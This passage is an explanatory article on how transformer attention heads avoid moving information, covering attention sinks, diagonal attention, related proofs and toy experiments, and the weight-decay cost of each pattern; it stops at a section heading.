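# How transformer attention heads ignore other tokens: attention sinks, diagonal attention and their costs

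## What an attention head does when no token is relevant

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one token's vector to another's. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see, and many heads have a narrow job, such as linking a verb's object back to the verb. That job does not apply to many tokens. The head must still distribute all of its attention, and what it adds to the token's vector depends on which tokens receive that attention.

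Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, identified what they called the apostrophe head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model that Google released in 2024. This head attends to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to BOS, the beginning-of-sequence marker placed before the text. Given the four tokens BOS, "I", an apostrophe and "m", the head attends to the apostrophe at "m" and to BOS at every other token. It does so because its raw scores are about 7 for an apostrophe in the preceding position, about 2 for BOS, and anything from just below 0 down to −12 for the rest.

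A year later Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the length of the vector that the same head takes from each token. It is shortest for BOS and longest for the apostrophe. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement in a program, because it makes a large change after an apostrophe and otherwise performs an approximate no-op (a no-op is an instruction that changes nothing).

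### From scores to output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running vector the residual stream. Every attention head adds its output to this vector, and so does every MLP, the feed-forward network that follows the heads in each layer and processes each token separately. Because these updates are additions, a head that should leave a token unchanged has to add the zero vector and does not need to copy the token's existing vector into its output.

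To decide what to add, a head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ meets the key of token $j$ in a dot product, which gives a score. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in a compact form. With $x_i$ for the vector that the head reads from token $i$, and $d_h$ for the length of the query and key vectors, the score is

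$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key weights. Most current language models also apply a causal mask, which lets a token see only itself and the tokens before it. The softmax function then turns the scores of the visible tokens into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

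Finally the head adds up what the visible tokens contribute, each in proportion to its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{VO}\, x_j$$

The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ is the product of the head's value and output weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, while $W_{VO}$ separately determines what an attended token contributes. The contribution $W_{VO}x_j$ does not depend on the query position $i$, so every query that attends to token $j$ receives the same vector, scaled only by the attention weight.

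The softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, because the exponential of a finite score is always positive, and it makes the weights for each query sum to one. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. Three tokens that all score −10 get a third of the attention each, just as they would if they all scored 10. Because the weights depend only on how the scores compare with each other, a head has no way to register that no token matched.

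How sharply a head favors one token over the others depends on the score margin $\kappa$, the amount by which that token's score exceeds every competing score. If one token leads $n$ others by exactly $\kappa$, its weight is $1/(1 + n e^{-\kappa})$. A margin of 5 gives it 98.7% of the attention against two competitors but only 13% against a thousand. Keeping 99% against a thousand competitors takes a margin of about 11.5. As the text gets longer, the head therefore needs a larger margin to ignore other tokens, whichever token it falls back on.

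### Three tokens and three patterns

Suppose the text so far is BOS, "the", "cat", and a head has nothing to fetch for "cat". For simplicity, let each contribution $W_{VO}x_j$ have two numbers: (0, 0.1) for BOS, (4, 0) for "the" and (0, 2) for "cat". The same head can then behave very differently depending on its scores.

| Pattern | Scores for BOS, "the", "cat" | Attention weights | Vector added to "cat" |
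|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (1.33, 0.70) |
| Attention sink | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0.03, 0.11) |
| Diagonal attention | 0, 0, 5 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 | (0.03, 1.97) |

If the scores are equal, information from "the" gets a third of the weight in the head's output for "cat", whether or not it is relevant. Averaging like this is sometimes a head's function. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found heads in the lower layers of the language model BERT that put at most about 10% of their attention on any single token, so their output is roughly an average over the whole sentence. In a head with a narrower function, this averaging adds noise to the output.

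The sink shrinks the vector added to "cat" from a length of about 1.5 to about 0.12. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the general reason. By the triangle inequality, a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of the vectors it attends to, which is 0.14 in this example. The output stays short only if BOS has both a high weight and a short vector. If BOS had contributed (3, 3), the same attention weights would have added a large vector to "cat".

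Even that large vector would have carried no information about the text, though. Under a causal mask, BOS at the start of a text attends only to itself, so its vector cannot depend on anything that follows. A head that attends to BOS therefore adds the same constant offset in every text. When an ordinary word stands first and serves as the sink, the offset varies with that word.

Diagonal attention suppresses "the" equally well, with 0.03 getting through in both cases. But the head now adds a vector of length 1.97, which is longer than the unwanted average and comes almost entirely from "cat". The head no longer moves information between tokens and acts as another layer that processes each token separately.

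### Separator tokens, null attention and sinks

Researchers noticed the idle attention well before anyone called it a sink. BERT reads text in both directions and has a separator token after each segment. Clark and colleagues found that separators received more than half of the attention in its layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's predictions, and Clark and colleagues proposed that the model uses this attention as a no-op. In the same year, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, reported that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, directed 57% of its attention to the first token. They called this null attention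 and left it out of their statistics. Attention weights alone can't show how much a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, also counted the lengths of the attended vectors and found that BERT's special tokens contributed little. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run language models on endless streams of text. They attributed the sinks to the softmax's fixed total, and said the first tokens become sinks because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

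The term has since spread to image models and multimodal models. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that a token is a sink only if it receives heavy attention and contributes little. This excludes the apostrophe in Gemma's head, which gets nearly all the attention of the token after it but contributes substantially.

### Ways to ignore other tokens

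The sink is the best-known answer to the softmax constraint, but on paper a head has several:

- It can attend to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention from many queries whatever its content and contributes almost nothing.
- It can use diagonal attention, in which a token attends to itself.
- It can spread its attention over tokens whose contributions cancel. Half the weight on a token offering (4, 0) and half on a token offering (−4, 0) adds up to zero.
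- It can have near-zero values throughout. If every visible token contributes almost nothing, the attention weights no longer matter.
- It can use local attention, concentrated on a token and its near neighbours, and so ignore at least the distant ones.

Cancelling and near-zero values seem to be the simplest options because they don't constrain the attention pattern, but a token has the same value vector for every query. In Gemma's apostrophe head, this causes a problem at the apostrophe token, where the head should write nothing because no apostrophe comes before it. The apostrophe can't simply attend to itself, because the next token, "m", has to collect a long vector from it, and the head would write that same vector into the apostrophe's own residual stream. Cancellation has a similar problem, because the contributions would have to sum to zero in every text where the head should write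 nothing, yet be useful individually whenever it should act. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain geometric conditions, a head that must write exactly zero can do so only with a sink.

Local attention lets a head ignore other tokens only partly. The head ignores distant tokens but still mixes each token with its neighbours, which are often the most relevant to it. Xiao and colleagues saw this pattern in the bottom two layers of Meta's Llama-2-7B, where attention went more to recent tokens, while the layers above attended heavily to the first token.

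For the same reason, previous-token attention, in which a token attends to the one just before it, does not belong on the list, though it can look idle. Vig and Belinkov describe a head in GPT-2 small that attends to the preceding token in almost the same way in every sentence. Its pattern varies with the text by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in 42% of cases the preceding token has a direct grammatical relation to the current one, and no other head in the model matched grammatical relations so well. The attention weights barely change, but the vector the head retrieves depends on what the preceding token is. Gemma's apostrophe head also attends to the previous token exactly when it is working.

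It is harder to tell whether a head with diagonal attention is idle. Barbero and colleagues (2024) found heads in Gemma 7B that attend almost purely to the current token. They noted that such a head in principle behaves like a residual connection, which already carries each token's vector forward unchanged, and wondered whether it might be a training "bug". The comparison is exact only if $W_{VO}$ returns its input unchanged, which it need not do. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that attend mainly to the present token and whose value-output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so in some directions they write back the negative of what they read. They tentatively suggest that these heads delete information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, which would be a useful function even though the heads ignore other tokens.

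### Hard and soft switches

Whether diagonal attention switches a head off depends on what "off" means. Súkeník and colleagues introduce two terms for this, both concerning dormant tokens, which are the tokens on which a given head has nothing to fetch from other tokens. A head has a hard switch if it can write zero on dormant tokens while still working on others. The definition includes the second condition because a head that wrote zero everywhere would be useless. Gemma's apostrophe head comes close to having a hard switch because it makes a large update at "m" and almost none elsewhere.

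A soft switch is a weaker requirement, but Súkeník and colleagues define it in two inconsistent ways. In their introduction, it only forbids communication between tokens and does not force a zero output. In their formal definitions, the output on a dormant token must be either zero or equal to the token's own vector. In the three-token example, diagonal attention meets the introduction's definition whatever $W_{VO}$ does to "cat", if we ignore the small leak from "the". It meets the formal definition only if the original vector for "cat" was (0, 2). The formal definition suits their toy tasks, in which a dormant token should leave the block at about twice its original length. But it would exclude the deleting heads that Elhage and colleagues describe, and most other interesting diagonal heads.

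The broad version is more useful, so here a soft switch means the ability to fetch nothing from other tokens, while still allowing an update computed from the token itself. A sink with a zero contribution meets both this standard and the stricter one, which allows no update. Diagonal attention meets only the soft standard, unless the token's own contribution is zero. Local attention and previous-token attention meet neither.

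Súkeník and colleagues stress that attention sinks and diagonal attention are properties of a head at a particular token, so in one head some dormant tokens may attend to BOS and others to themselves. Trained heads only approximate either pattern, because the softmax never gives a competing token a weight of exactly zero. Anyone who counts sinks or diagonal heads therefore has to choose a cut-off. Súkeník and colleagues label a head a sink once BOS takes at least 40% of its attention. A head with that label may still place up to 60% of its attention on tokens that contribute a great deal.

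## Proofs and toy models of heads that write nothing

A head that never needs to write anything can have all its weights at zero, which makes its output zero wherever it attends. Training favors this solution because it usually penalizes large weights. The problem is harder only for a head that must write something for some tokens and nothing for others, because its value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ and each token's contribution are the same in both cases. For idealized heads of this kind, there are now proofs that only an attention sink provides a hard switch between writing and not writing.

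### Why cancellation and self-attention fail

Súkeník and colleagues consider a head that receives two kinds of token besides BOS. The head must output zero on a dormant token, and the vector of some earlier token other than BOS on a copy-paste token. They also assume that BOS contributes nothing ($W_{VO}x_0 = 0$), so the head can always output zero on a dormant token by attending fully to BOS. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) provide some support for the assumption about BOS in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, where they find that the value vectors of BOS in Llama 3.1-8B are on average much shorter than those of other tokens.

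In their Proposition 6.1, Súkeník and colleagues prove that a dormant token has no other way to do it if two conditions hold:

- Across the training data, the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs (leaving BOS aside). This holds if the copy-paste tokens, between them, copy every independent direction at least once.
- In every sequence, the token vectors are either linearly independent or lie in a strict half-space, meaning that some direction $u$ has a positive dot product with all of them.

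Every output is a weighted sum of the vectors $W_{VO}x_j$. If the outputs span as many dimensions as the inputs, $W_{VO}$ therefore can't send any nonzero combination of input vectors to zero. This rules out a dormant token that attends to itself and contributes nothing, because $W_{VO}x_i$ can't be zero.

Now suppose that a dormant token $i$ spreads some of its attention over tokens other than BOS and still gets a zero output:

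$$0 = \sum_{j \ge 1} a_{ij} W_{VO}x_j = W_{VO}\Big(\sum_{j \ge 1} a_{ij}x_j\Big)$$

Since $W_{VO}$ sends no nonzero combination to zero, the mixture in the brackets must be zero. If the token vectors are linearly independent, this is possible only if all the weights in the sum are zero. If they lie in a half-space, every $x_j$ has a positive dot product with $u$, and because attention weights are never negative, so does the mixture unless every weight is zero. In both cases the weights in the sum must all be zero, so BOS has all the attention.

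Two-dimensional tokens are enough to illustrate the conditions. Suppose $W_{VO}$ returns its input unchanged and the two available tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). However a head divides its attention between them, its output has length at least 0.71. If the second token is (−1, 0) instead, splitting attention equally gives an output of exactly zero. These two vectors are linearly dependent, and no line through the origin has both of them on the same side.

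The condition on dimensions requires little data. If the inputs span $R$ independent directions that occur about equally often, Súkeník and colleagues estimate that roughly $R \log R$ examples are enough to copy each one at least once, which is about 270 for 64 directions. The argument does not apply to BOS, but only because no copy-paste token ever needs BOS's content, so the head can set its contribution to zero without losing anything.

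The converse also holds, for the reason given at the start. If a head trained to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and weight size makes some tokens attend to a BOS that contributes nothing, it must write something on other tokens. Otherwise, training could have set all its weights to zero without reducing accuracy.

### How far pretrained models meet the conditions

Súkeník and colleagues checked both conditions in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, using children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia text and Python code. To test the half-space condition, they measured the cosine similarity between BOS and 256 other tokens as the vectors entered each attention layer. In the inner layers, every similarity was negative. The tokens all point away from BOS, so the direction opposite to BOS can serve as $u$.

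They took sequences with as many tokens as the head's value vectors have entries, and computed how many dimensions the value vectors in each sequence span. The number was close to the maximum in the middle layers. The exceptions came from GPT-2 on Python code, where the samples repeat many tokens.

This second check is weaker than the proposition requires. The proof concerns a head whose $W_{VO}$ can preserve every dimension of its input. In GPT-2 small, a token's vector has 768 numbers but each head's value vector has only 64, so $W_{VO}$ must discard at least 704 dimensions. If the inputs span more than 64 dimensions, the outputs can't match them. A token could then contribute nothing to a head simply because its vector lies in the dimensions the head discards.

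The measured ranks show that the value vectors in a sequence of about 64 tokens are nearly independent, which leaves little room for cancellation in short texts. Longer texts have more value vectors than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be independent. Whether they can cancel then depends on whether they lie in a half-space. The comparison with BOS does not settle this, because it uses the vectors before $W_{VO}$ acts on them.

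The copy-paste task resembles what many heads do. Súkeník and colleagues counted heads that place at least 60% of their attention on BOS and the preceding token combined, with at least 10% on each. These make up 16% of heads in GPT-2, 13% in Llama 3.1-8B and 21% in Gemma 7B.

A sink is useful only if the head can steer its dormant tokens there. For every dormant token $j$, BOS must score higher than every other token $i$:

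$$x_j^\top W_{QK}\,x_0 > x_j^\top W_{QK}\,x_i$$

By Proposition 4.1 in the same paper, a query-key matrix with this property exists exactly when the dormant tokens $x_j$ all lie in a half-space and the differences $x_0 - x_i$ between BOS and its competitors all lie in a half-space, possibly a different one. Suppose $u$ has a positive dot product with every dormant token and $v$ has a positive dot product with every difference. Then the matrix $W_{QK} = uv^\top$ works, because the lead of BOS over token $i$ is the product of two positive numbers, $(u^\top x_j)(v^\top(x_0 - x_i))$. Multiplying the matrix by a large enough constant makes the lead as large as the softmax requires.

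The half-spaces are necessary because, without them, two dormant tokens could have opposite vectors, $x$ and $-x$. If BOS then scored higher than another token for $x$, it would score lower by the same amount for $-x$, whatever $W_{QK}$ is. In the inner layers, the tokens' negative similarities to BOS rule out such a pair, and $u$ can point away from BOS and $v$ towards it. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that any head in those layers can form any sink pattern. This is slightly too strong, because the proposition does not constrain where the remaining tokens attend, whereas a useful head has to use a single $W_{QK}$ to send its dormant tokens to BOS and its active tokens elsewhere.

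### Ran-Milo's trigger task

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion while allowing for small errors and without assuming that BOS contributes nothing. The task is a simplified version of what Gemma's apostrophe head does. Each sequence starts with BOS and contains exactly one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS, and everywhere else it must output zero. For the sequence BOS, $p$, $q$, trigger $t$, $r$, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, $(p+q+t)/3$ and 0.

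Three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. The error $\eta$ is the largest distance between output and target at any position of any possible sequence, so a large failure makes $\eta$ large even if it is rare.

Theorem 1 concerns a single softmax attention layer. For any target attention weight below 1 and any probability below 1, there is an error level below which every model puts at least that much attention on BOS at all non-trigger positions, with at least that probability. BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the task limits the length of its contribution to at most $\eta$.

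The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model has a tiny error $\eta$, yet gives an ordinary token $z$ a weight of at least $\gamma$ at some position where it should output zero. Removing other tokens from a softmax can only raise the weights of those that remain, so $z$ gets at least as much attention in a very short sequence. The output there must also be nearly zero, and few other tokens are left to cancel $z$'s contribution. Ran-Milo shows that $W_{VO}z$ then has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. With an error of 0.001 and a weight of 0.1, that bound is 0.04.

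If this happens with more than negligible probability, the head suppresses a whole range of tokens. Among them are two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ by a fixed amount in one content coordinate and agree in all the others. When each is placed between BOS and the same trigger $t$, the correct outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$. But the head receives almost nothing from BOS, $z$ or $z'$, so both of its outputs are close to multiples of $W_{VO}t$ and can differ noticeably only along that vector. Because there are at least two content coordinates, Ran-Milo can choose the one where $z$ and $z'$ differ so that the correct outputs also differ in another direction. The model must therefore make an error of a fixed size, which contradicts the assumption that its error is tiny.

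Positions after the trigger need a further step because the head must also ignore the trigger there. When the trigger comes directly after BOS, the correct output is the trigger's own vector, which has length at least 1. The trigger's contribution must therefore have length at least $1-2\eta$. Later tokens can give the trigger at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$ of their attention, or about 4% when the error $\eta$ is 0.01.

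#### Several layers

Theorem 2 covers models with several attention layers and is much weaker. For nearly all inputs whose trigger is in third place or later, at least one layer must put almost all its attention on BOS from at least one non-trigger position. The theorem does not specify which layer or position.

The models in this theorem also lack the residual connections and MLPs of a real transformer. Without them, the layers multiply out to a single linear map with combined attention weights, so the single-layer argument still applies. But the estimate weakens quickly with depth. If every layer puts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of a token's attention on tokens other than BOS, the proof can guarantee only a combined weight of $\varepsilon^D$ on those tokens after $D$ layers. For a share of 0.1 and four layers, that is 0.0001, so the theorem constrains the model only if the error is extremely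 small.

#### The same task without softmax

Theorem 3 shows that the softmax is responsible. ReLU attention replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive scores unchanged, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly without attending to BOS. Its score is 1 if the querying token is the trigger and the other token is not BOS, and 0 otherwise. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens after BOS gives the required average at the trigger. At every other position all the weights are zero, so the output is too.

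The experiments used 16-token sequences with content coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Ran-Milo trained each model until its largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. The single-layer softmax model placed nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation over 1,000 test sequences. The ReLU model reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on BOS.

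The larger models in these experiments had residual connections. In a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer, every head formed a strong sink. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention at any later position. ReLU models of both sizes formed no sinks. These results don't show how replacing softmax with ReLU affects language models, which have to learn far more than this one task.

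#### The objection about positions

Súkeník and colleagues object to an assumption in Ran-Milo's task. The proof moves a token from wherever it received attention to position 2, just before a trigger at position 3. This works only if any pair of token vectors that can occur together at two positions can also occur at positions 2 and 3. In a model that adds position information to its token vectors, the vector of a word at position 50 may never occur at position 2. The objection is fair, and Proposition 6.1 avoids the problem because its proof never moves a token.

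They also claim to recover Ran-Milo's main theorem from a more general version of their proposition. In the trigger task, every token except BOS carries either the trigger marker or the ordinary marker. All these vectors therefore have a dot product of exactly 1 with the sum of the two marker directions, which puts them in a half-space. The correct outputs at the triggers span every dimension that the non-BOS tokens use, so an accurate model can't lose any of them. Suppose that $W_{VO}$ never shrinks a vector in this space to less than a fraction $\mu$ of its length. A token that gives BOS the weight $a$ then satisfies

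$$1 - a \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\eta}{\mu}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and an error of 0.01, BOS receives at least 94% of the attention. The claim holds for a single layer, and the result is stronger than Ran-Milo's because it applies to every sequence, not just with high probability, and the attention to other tokens shrinks in proportion to the error. The result isn't quite a corollary, because the general theorem covers only outputs of exactly zero and Súkeník and colleagues have to repeat the same two steps with error terms. They do not recover the theorem about several layers.

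### How short the sink's contribution must be

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, start from a head that already has a sink and ask how much the sink token can contribute if the head writes almost nothing. Suppose that a set of queries each give the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their attention, that the head's output for each of them is at most $\delta$ long, and that no token's contribution is longer than $V_{\max}$. The sink's contribution $v_s$ then satisfies

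$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention, so together they can cancel a sink contribution of length at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. Any excess remains in the output.

If a head's output has length at most 0.1 and its longest contribution has length 8, a sink with 99% of the attention can contribute a vector no longer than 0.18, and a sink with 95% can contribute one no longer than 0.53. At 40%, the cut-off that Súkeník and colleagues use to label heads as sinks, the bound is 12.25, which constrains nothing because it exceeds the longest contribution in the head. A head with that label could in principle write zero because a long vector from BOS cancels the other contributions.

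Fesser and colleagues then tested which solution training produces. They gave a single attention head sequences of 32 random vectors, each with 64 numbers, and marked the first as BOS. A fixed direction divided the tokens into two halves. For dormant tokens, which had a positive dot product with this direction, the head had to output zero. For the rest, the active tokens, it had to output the token's own vector. Diagonal attention is the natural pattern for the active tokens, so the experiment mainly tested how the head would handle the dormant ones. In all the runs they tested, training produced a sink with a value vector close to zero, never cancellation.

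However, the alternatives were weak in this task. If the value-output matrix sends $x$ to zero, it also sends $-x$ to zero, and $-x$ is active whenever $x$ is dormant. Self-attention with a zero contribution is therefore impossible. Exact cancellation is almost certainly impossible too, because 32 random vectors in 64 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. Both arguments ignore the normalization and position vectors that the model applies first. Rough cancellation was possible, since an even average of 32 random vectors is only about 18% as long as one of them. Training did better than rough cancellation and found the solution that the proofs single out, but no other exact solution was available.

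In a variant of the task, dormant tokens again needed no update, but active tokens had to erase their own vectors from the residual stream, much as happens in the deleting heads that Elhage and colleagues describe. Dormant tokens gave 99.29% of their attention to the sink, and active tokens gave it 1.22%. The sink's contribution had an average length of 0.063, against 7.872 for ordinary tokens. With these averages, the bound above limits the length of the sink's contribution to about 0.056 plus the length of the head's output, so the trained sink's contribution is about as short as the bound requires.

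Fesser and colleagues also altered the trained head:

| Change to the head | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 |
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | 0.0187 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value vector | 0.500 |
| Block attention to the sink and rescale the other weights | 0.144 |

The third change leaves all the attention weights as they were, so the damage comes entirely from the vector that the sink now contributes.

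The trained head's query-key matrix had one singular value far larger than the rest, so it responded mainly to one direction. A control model trained with almost no dormant tokens had no such dominant singular value. The matrix $uv^\top$ from Proposition 4.1 is the extreme case, with exactly one nonzero singular value.

In another task, Fesser and colleagues required a model to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. The model learned to give that token more than 90% of the attention, and the token's value vector stayed about as long as those of the other tokens. The attention pattern looks like a sink, but the head sends information to the whole sequence.

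### How sinks grow during training

None of the proofs so far describes how a model learns a sink. Guo and colleagues studied this with a task called bigram-backcopy, which Ran-Milo and Súkeník and colleagues built on for their own tasks. The data are sequences of characters in which the next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But when the current character is "t", "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the character before it. For example, "h" then "e" is followed by another "h".

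Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one MLP on this task. At the three trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters it attended to BOS, which had the shortest value vector. Removing the head's output did not worsen predictions after ordinary characters, but it made predictions after triggers worse than random guesses. Removing the MLP made predictions after ordinary characters nearly random, but copying still worked far better than chance. The head can stay dormant on ordinary characters because the MLP already predicts what follows them.

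The model learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. The attention to BOS nevertheless kept growing and the value vector of BOS kept shrinking. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which the MLP is already perfect and only two things still change: the score $s$ that ordinary characters give BOS, and the vector $\beta$ that BOS contributes. All other scores are zero. With $M$ further tokens that contribute the vectors $v_j$, the head adds

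$$\frac{e^{s}\beta + \sum_j v_j}{e^{s} + M}$$

to the scores for the next character. The MLP's prediction is already correct, so anything the head adds makes it worse, unless it raises the scores of all characters equally. (The final softmax ignores an equal rise.)

If $\beta$ is such an equal rise, a higher $s$ always helps, because it reduces the other tokens' share of attention. The benefit shrinks as $s$ grows, so $s$ grows logarithmically. After training time $t$, it is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ plus a bounded term, and each tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15. If $s$ is instead large and fixed, training removes everything from $\beta$ except the equal rise. If $\beta$ starts as random numbers, this shortens it by a factor of about the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 8 for the 64 characters here. A short $\beta$ makes BOS a better token to attend to, and more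 attention to BOS increases the pressure to shorten $\beta$, which Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement.

The trained transformer behaved roughly as predicted. The lead of BOS grew about logarithmically between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then sped up, and levelled off at around 100,000. With ReLU attention instead of softmax, the model reached the best possible accuracy after 200 steps. The scores for BOS did not rise and its value vector did not shrink. In OLMo-7B, a language model with public training checkpoints, the BOS value vectors shrank during training and the scores for BOS became nearly identical across queries, as the theory predicts, but the evidence on logarithmic growth was inconclusive.

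Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, under the same theorem, training could in principle stop at any value of $s$, including a small one. If $s = 0$, BOS gets no more attention than any other token, but the head still writes zero if $\beta$ equals minus the sum of the other contributions. The head then writes zero by cancellation, with BOS supplying the opposing vector. Guo and colleagues note only that trained models end up with a large $s$ in practice.

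A likely reason is that the simplified model assumes every sequence contains the same number of each character. In real text, the sum of the $v_j$ changes from one sequence to the next while $\beta$ stays the same, so BOS can't cancel every sum, whereas a large $s$ works for every sequence. Proposition 6.1 excludes this form of cancellation by assuming that BOS contributes nothing.

Súkeník and colleagues also criticize the account for presenting the sink as one possible mechanism without proving that it is the only one, and for starting near the end of training, when attention already shows some sink behavior. The simplified model does take the main attention pattern as given, so it explains why a weak sink becomes strong better than it explains where the weak sink comes from.

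### Small outputs instead of zero

Real heads may not need to write exactly zero, and Proposition 6.1 is of little use if small outputs are acceptable. The minimum length of a mixture of ordinary tokens depends on how strongly their vectors point away from BOS. If all of them have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.05 or lower with BOS, a mixture could be as short as 0.05 before $W_{VO}$ acts on it. The proposition requires only that the similarities are negative, so the minimum could be even smaller. Token vectors in trained models tend to point in similar directions, so most averages will be much longer than this, but the proof would not constrain a head for which 5% of a normal output is small enough.

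Allowing small outputs doesn't necessarily eliminate sinks, though. Fesser and colleagues repeated their damping task but required the head to output a fixed fraction of each dormant token's vector instead of zero. Sinks still formed, and became stronger as the fraction fell. This makes sense if the value-output matrix returns its input unchanged and the sink contributes nothing, because a token can then output 10% of its own vector by putting 10% of its attention on itself and 90% on the sink. The share of dormant tokens mattered less. Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens were dormant, but they also formed at 10% and 90%.

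The proofs also consider each head's output in isolation, but the residual stream receives the sum of all the heads' outputs in a layer and then the output of the MLP. If BOS contributes the same nonzero vector in every text, another head or the MLP can learn to subtract it. A head whose output is never exactly zero could then do as well as one that can switch off completely.

The largest idealization in all these tasks is the target output, which the researchers set to zero, or close to it, on dormant tokens. A language model is instead trained to predict text, and on many tokens an update computed from the token itself may be harmless or even useful. If a head may write such an update, it needs only a soft switch, and diagonal attention becomes a real alternative to the sink. These proofs can't be used to predict which of the two patterns a head will learn in that case, and the size of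 the weights each needs becomes important.

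## The cost in weights of a sink and of diagonal attention

Language models usually train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If two attention patterns serve a head equally well, weight decay favors the one that needs smaller weights. Súkeník and colleagues argue that a sink often needs smaller weights than diagonal attention, and that this can explain why pretrained models use sinks more.

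### From squared weights to the nuclear norm

Weight decay acts on the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ separately, but the attention pattern depends only on their product $W_{QK}$. Many pairs have the same product, so the weight-decay penalty for a pattern is the smallest penalty among the pairs that produce it.

The same question is easy to answer for single numbers. To get a product of 9, one can multiply 1 by 9, which gives a sum of squares of 82, or 3 by 3, which gives 18. The even split is always cheapest, and it costs twice the product. For matrices the corresponding identity is

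$$\min_{W_Q^\top W_K = W_{QK}} \left(\|W_Q\|_F^2 + \|W_K\|_F^2\right) = 2\,\|W_{QK}\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix scales vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

The proof uses the fact that the nuclear norm of $W_Q^\top W_K$ is at most $\|W_Q\|_F\,\|W_K\|_F$, which is at most half the sum of the two squared norms. So $\|W_Q\|_F^2 + \|W_K\|_F^2$ is at least $2\|W_{QK}\|_*$ for any pair with $W_Q^\top W_K = W_{QK}$. If $W_{QK} = USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the pair $W_Q = S^{1/2}U^\top$ and $W_K = S^{1/2}V^\top$ reaches this minimum.

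Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) showed in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that training tends towards this even split. They proved that penalizing the squared entries of two factor matrices gives the same local minima as penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, provided the product is limited to ranks the factors can produce. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the gap between the two penalties also shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. The nuclear norm can therefore influence a model long before training converges.

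A nuclear-norm penalty favors matrices of low rank, which have few nonzero singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed this effect in a linear network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. With suitably normalized data, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ reduces each singular value of the product by $\lambda$, or to zero if it is smaller than $\lambda$. At a strength of 0.3, singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0. With a single matrix, the penalty would instead divide all three by 1.3, leaving about 0.77, 0.38 and 0.15, and the rank would not change.

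### Sink and diagonal attention with 256 tokens

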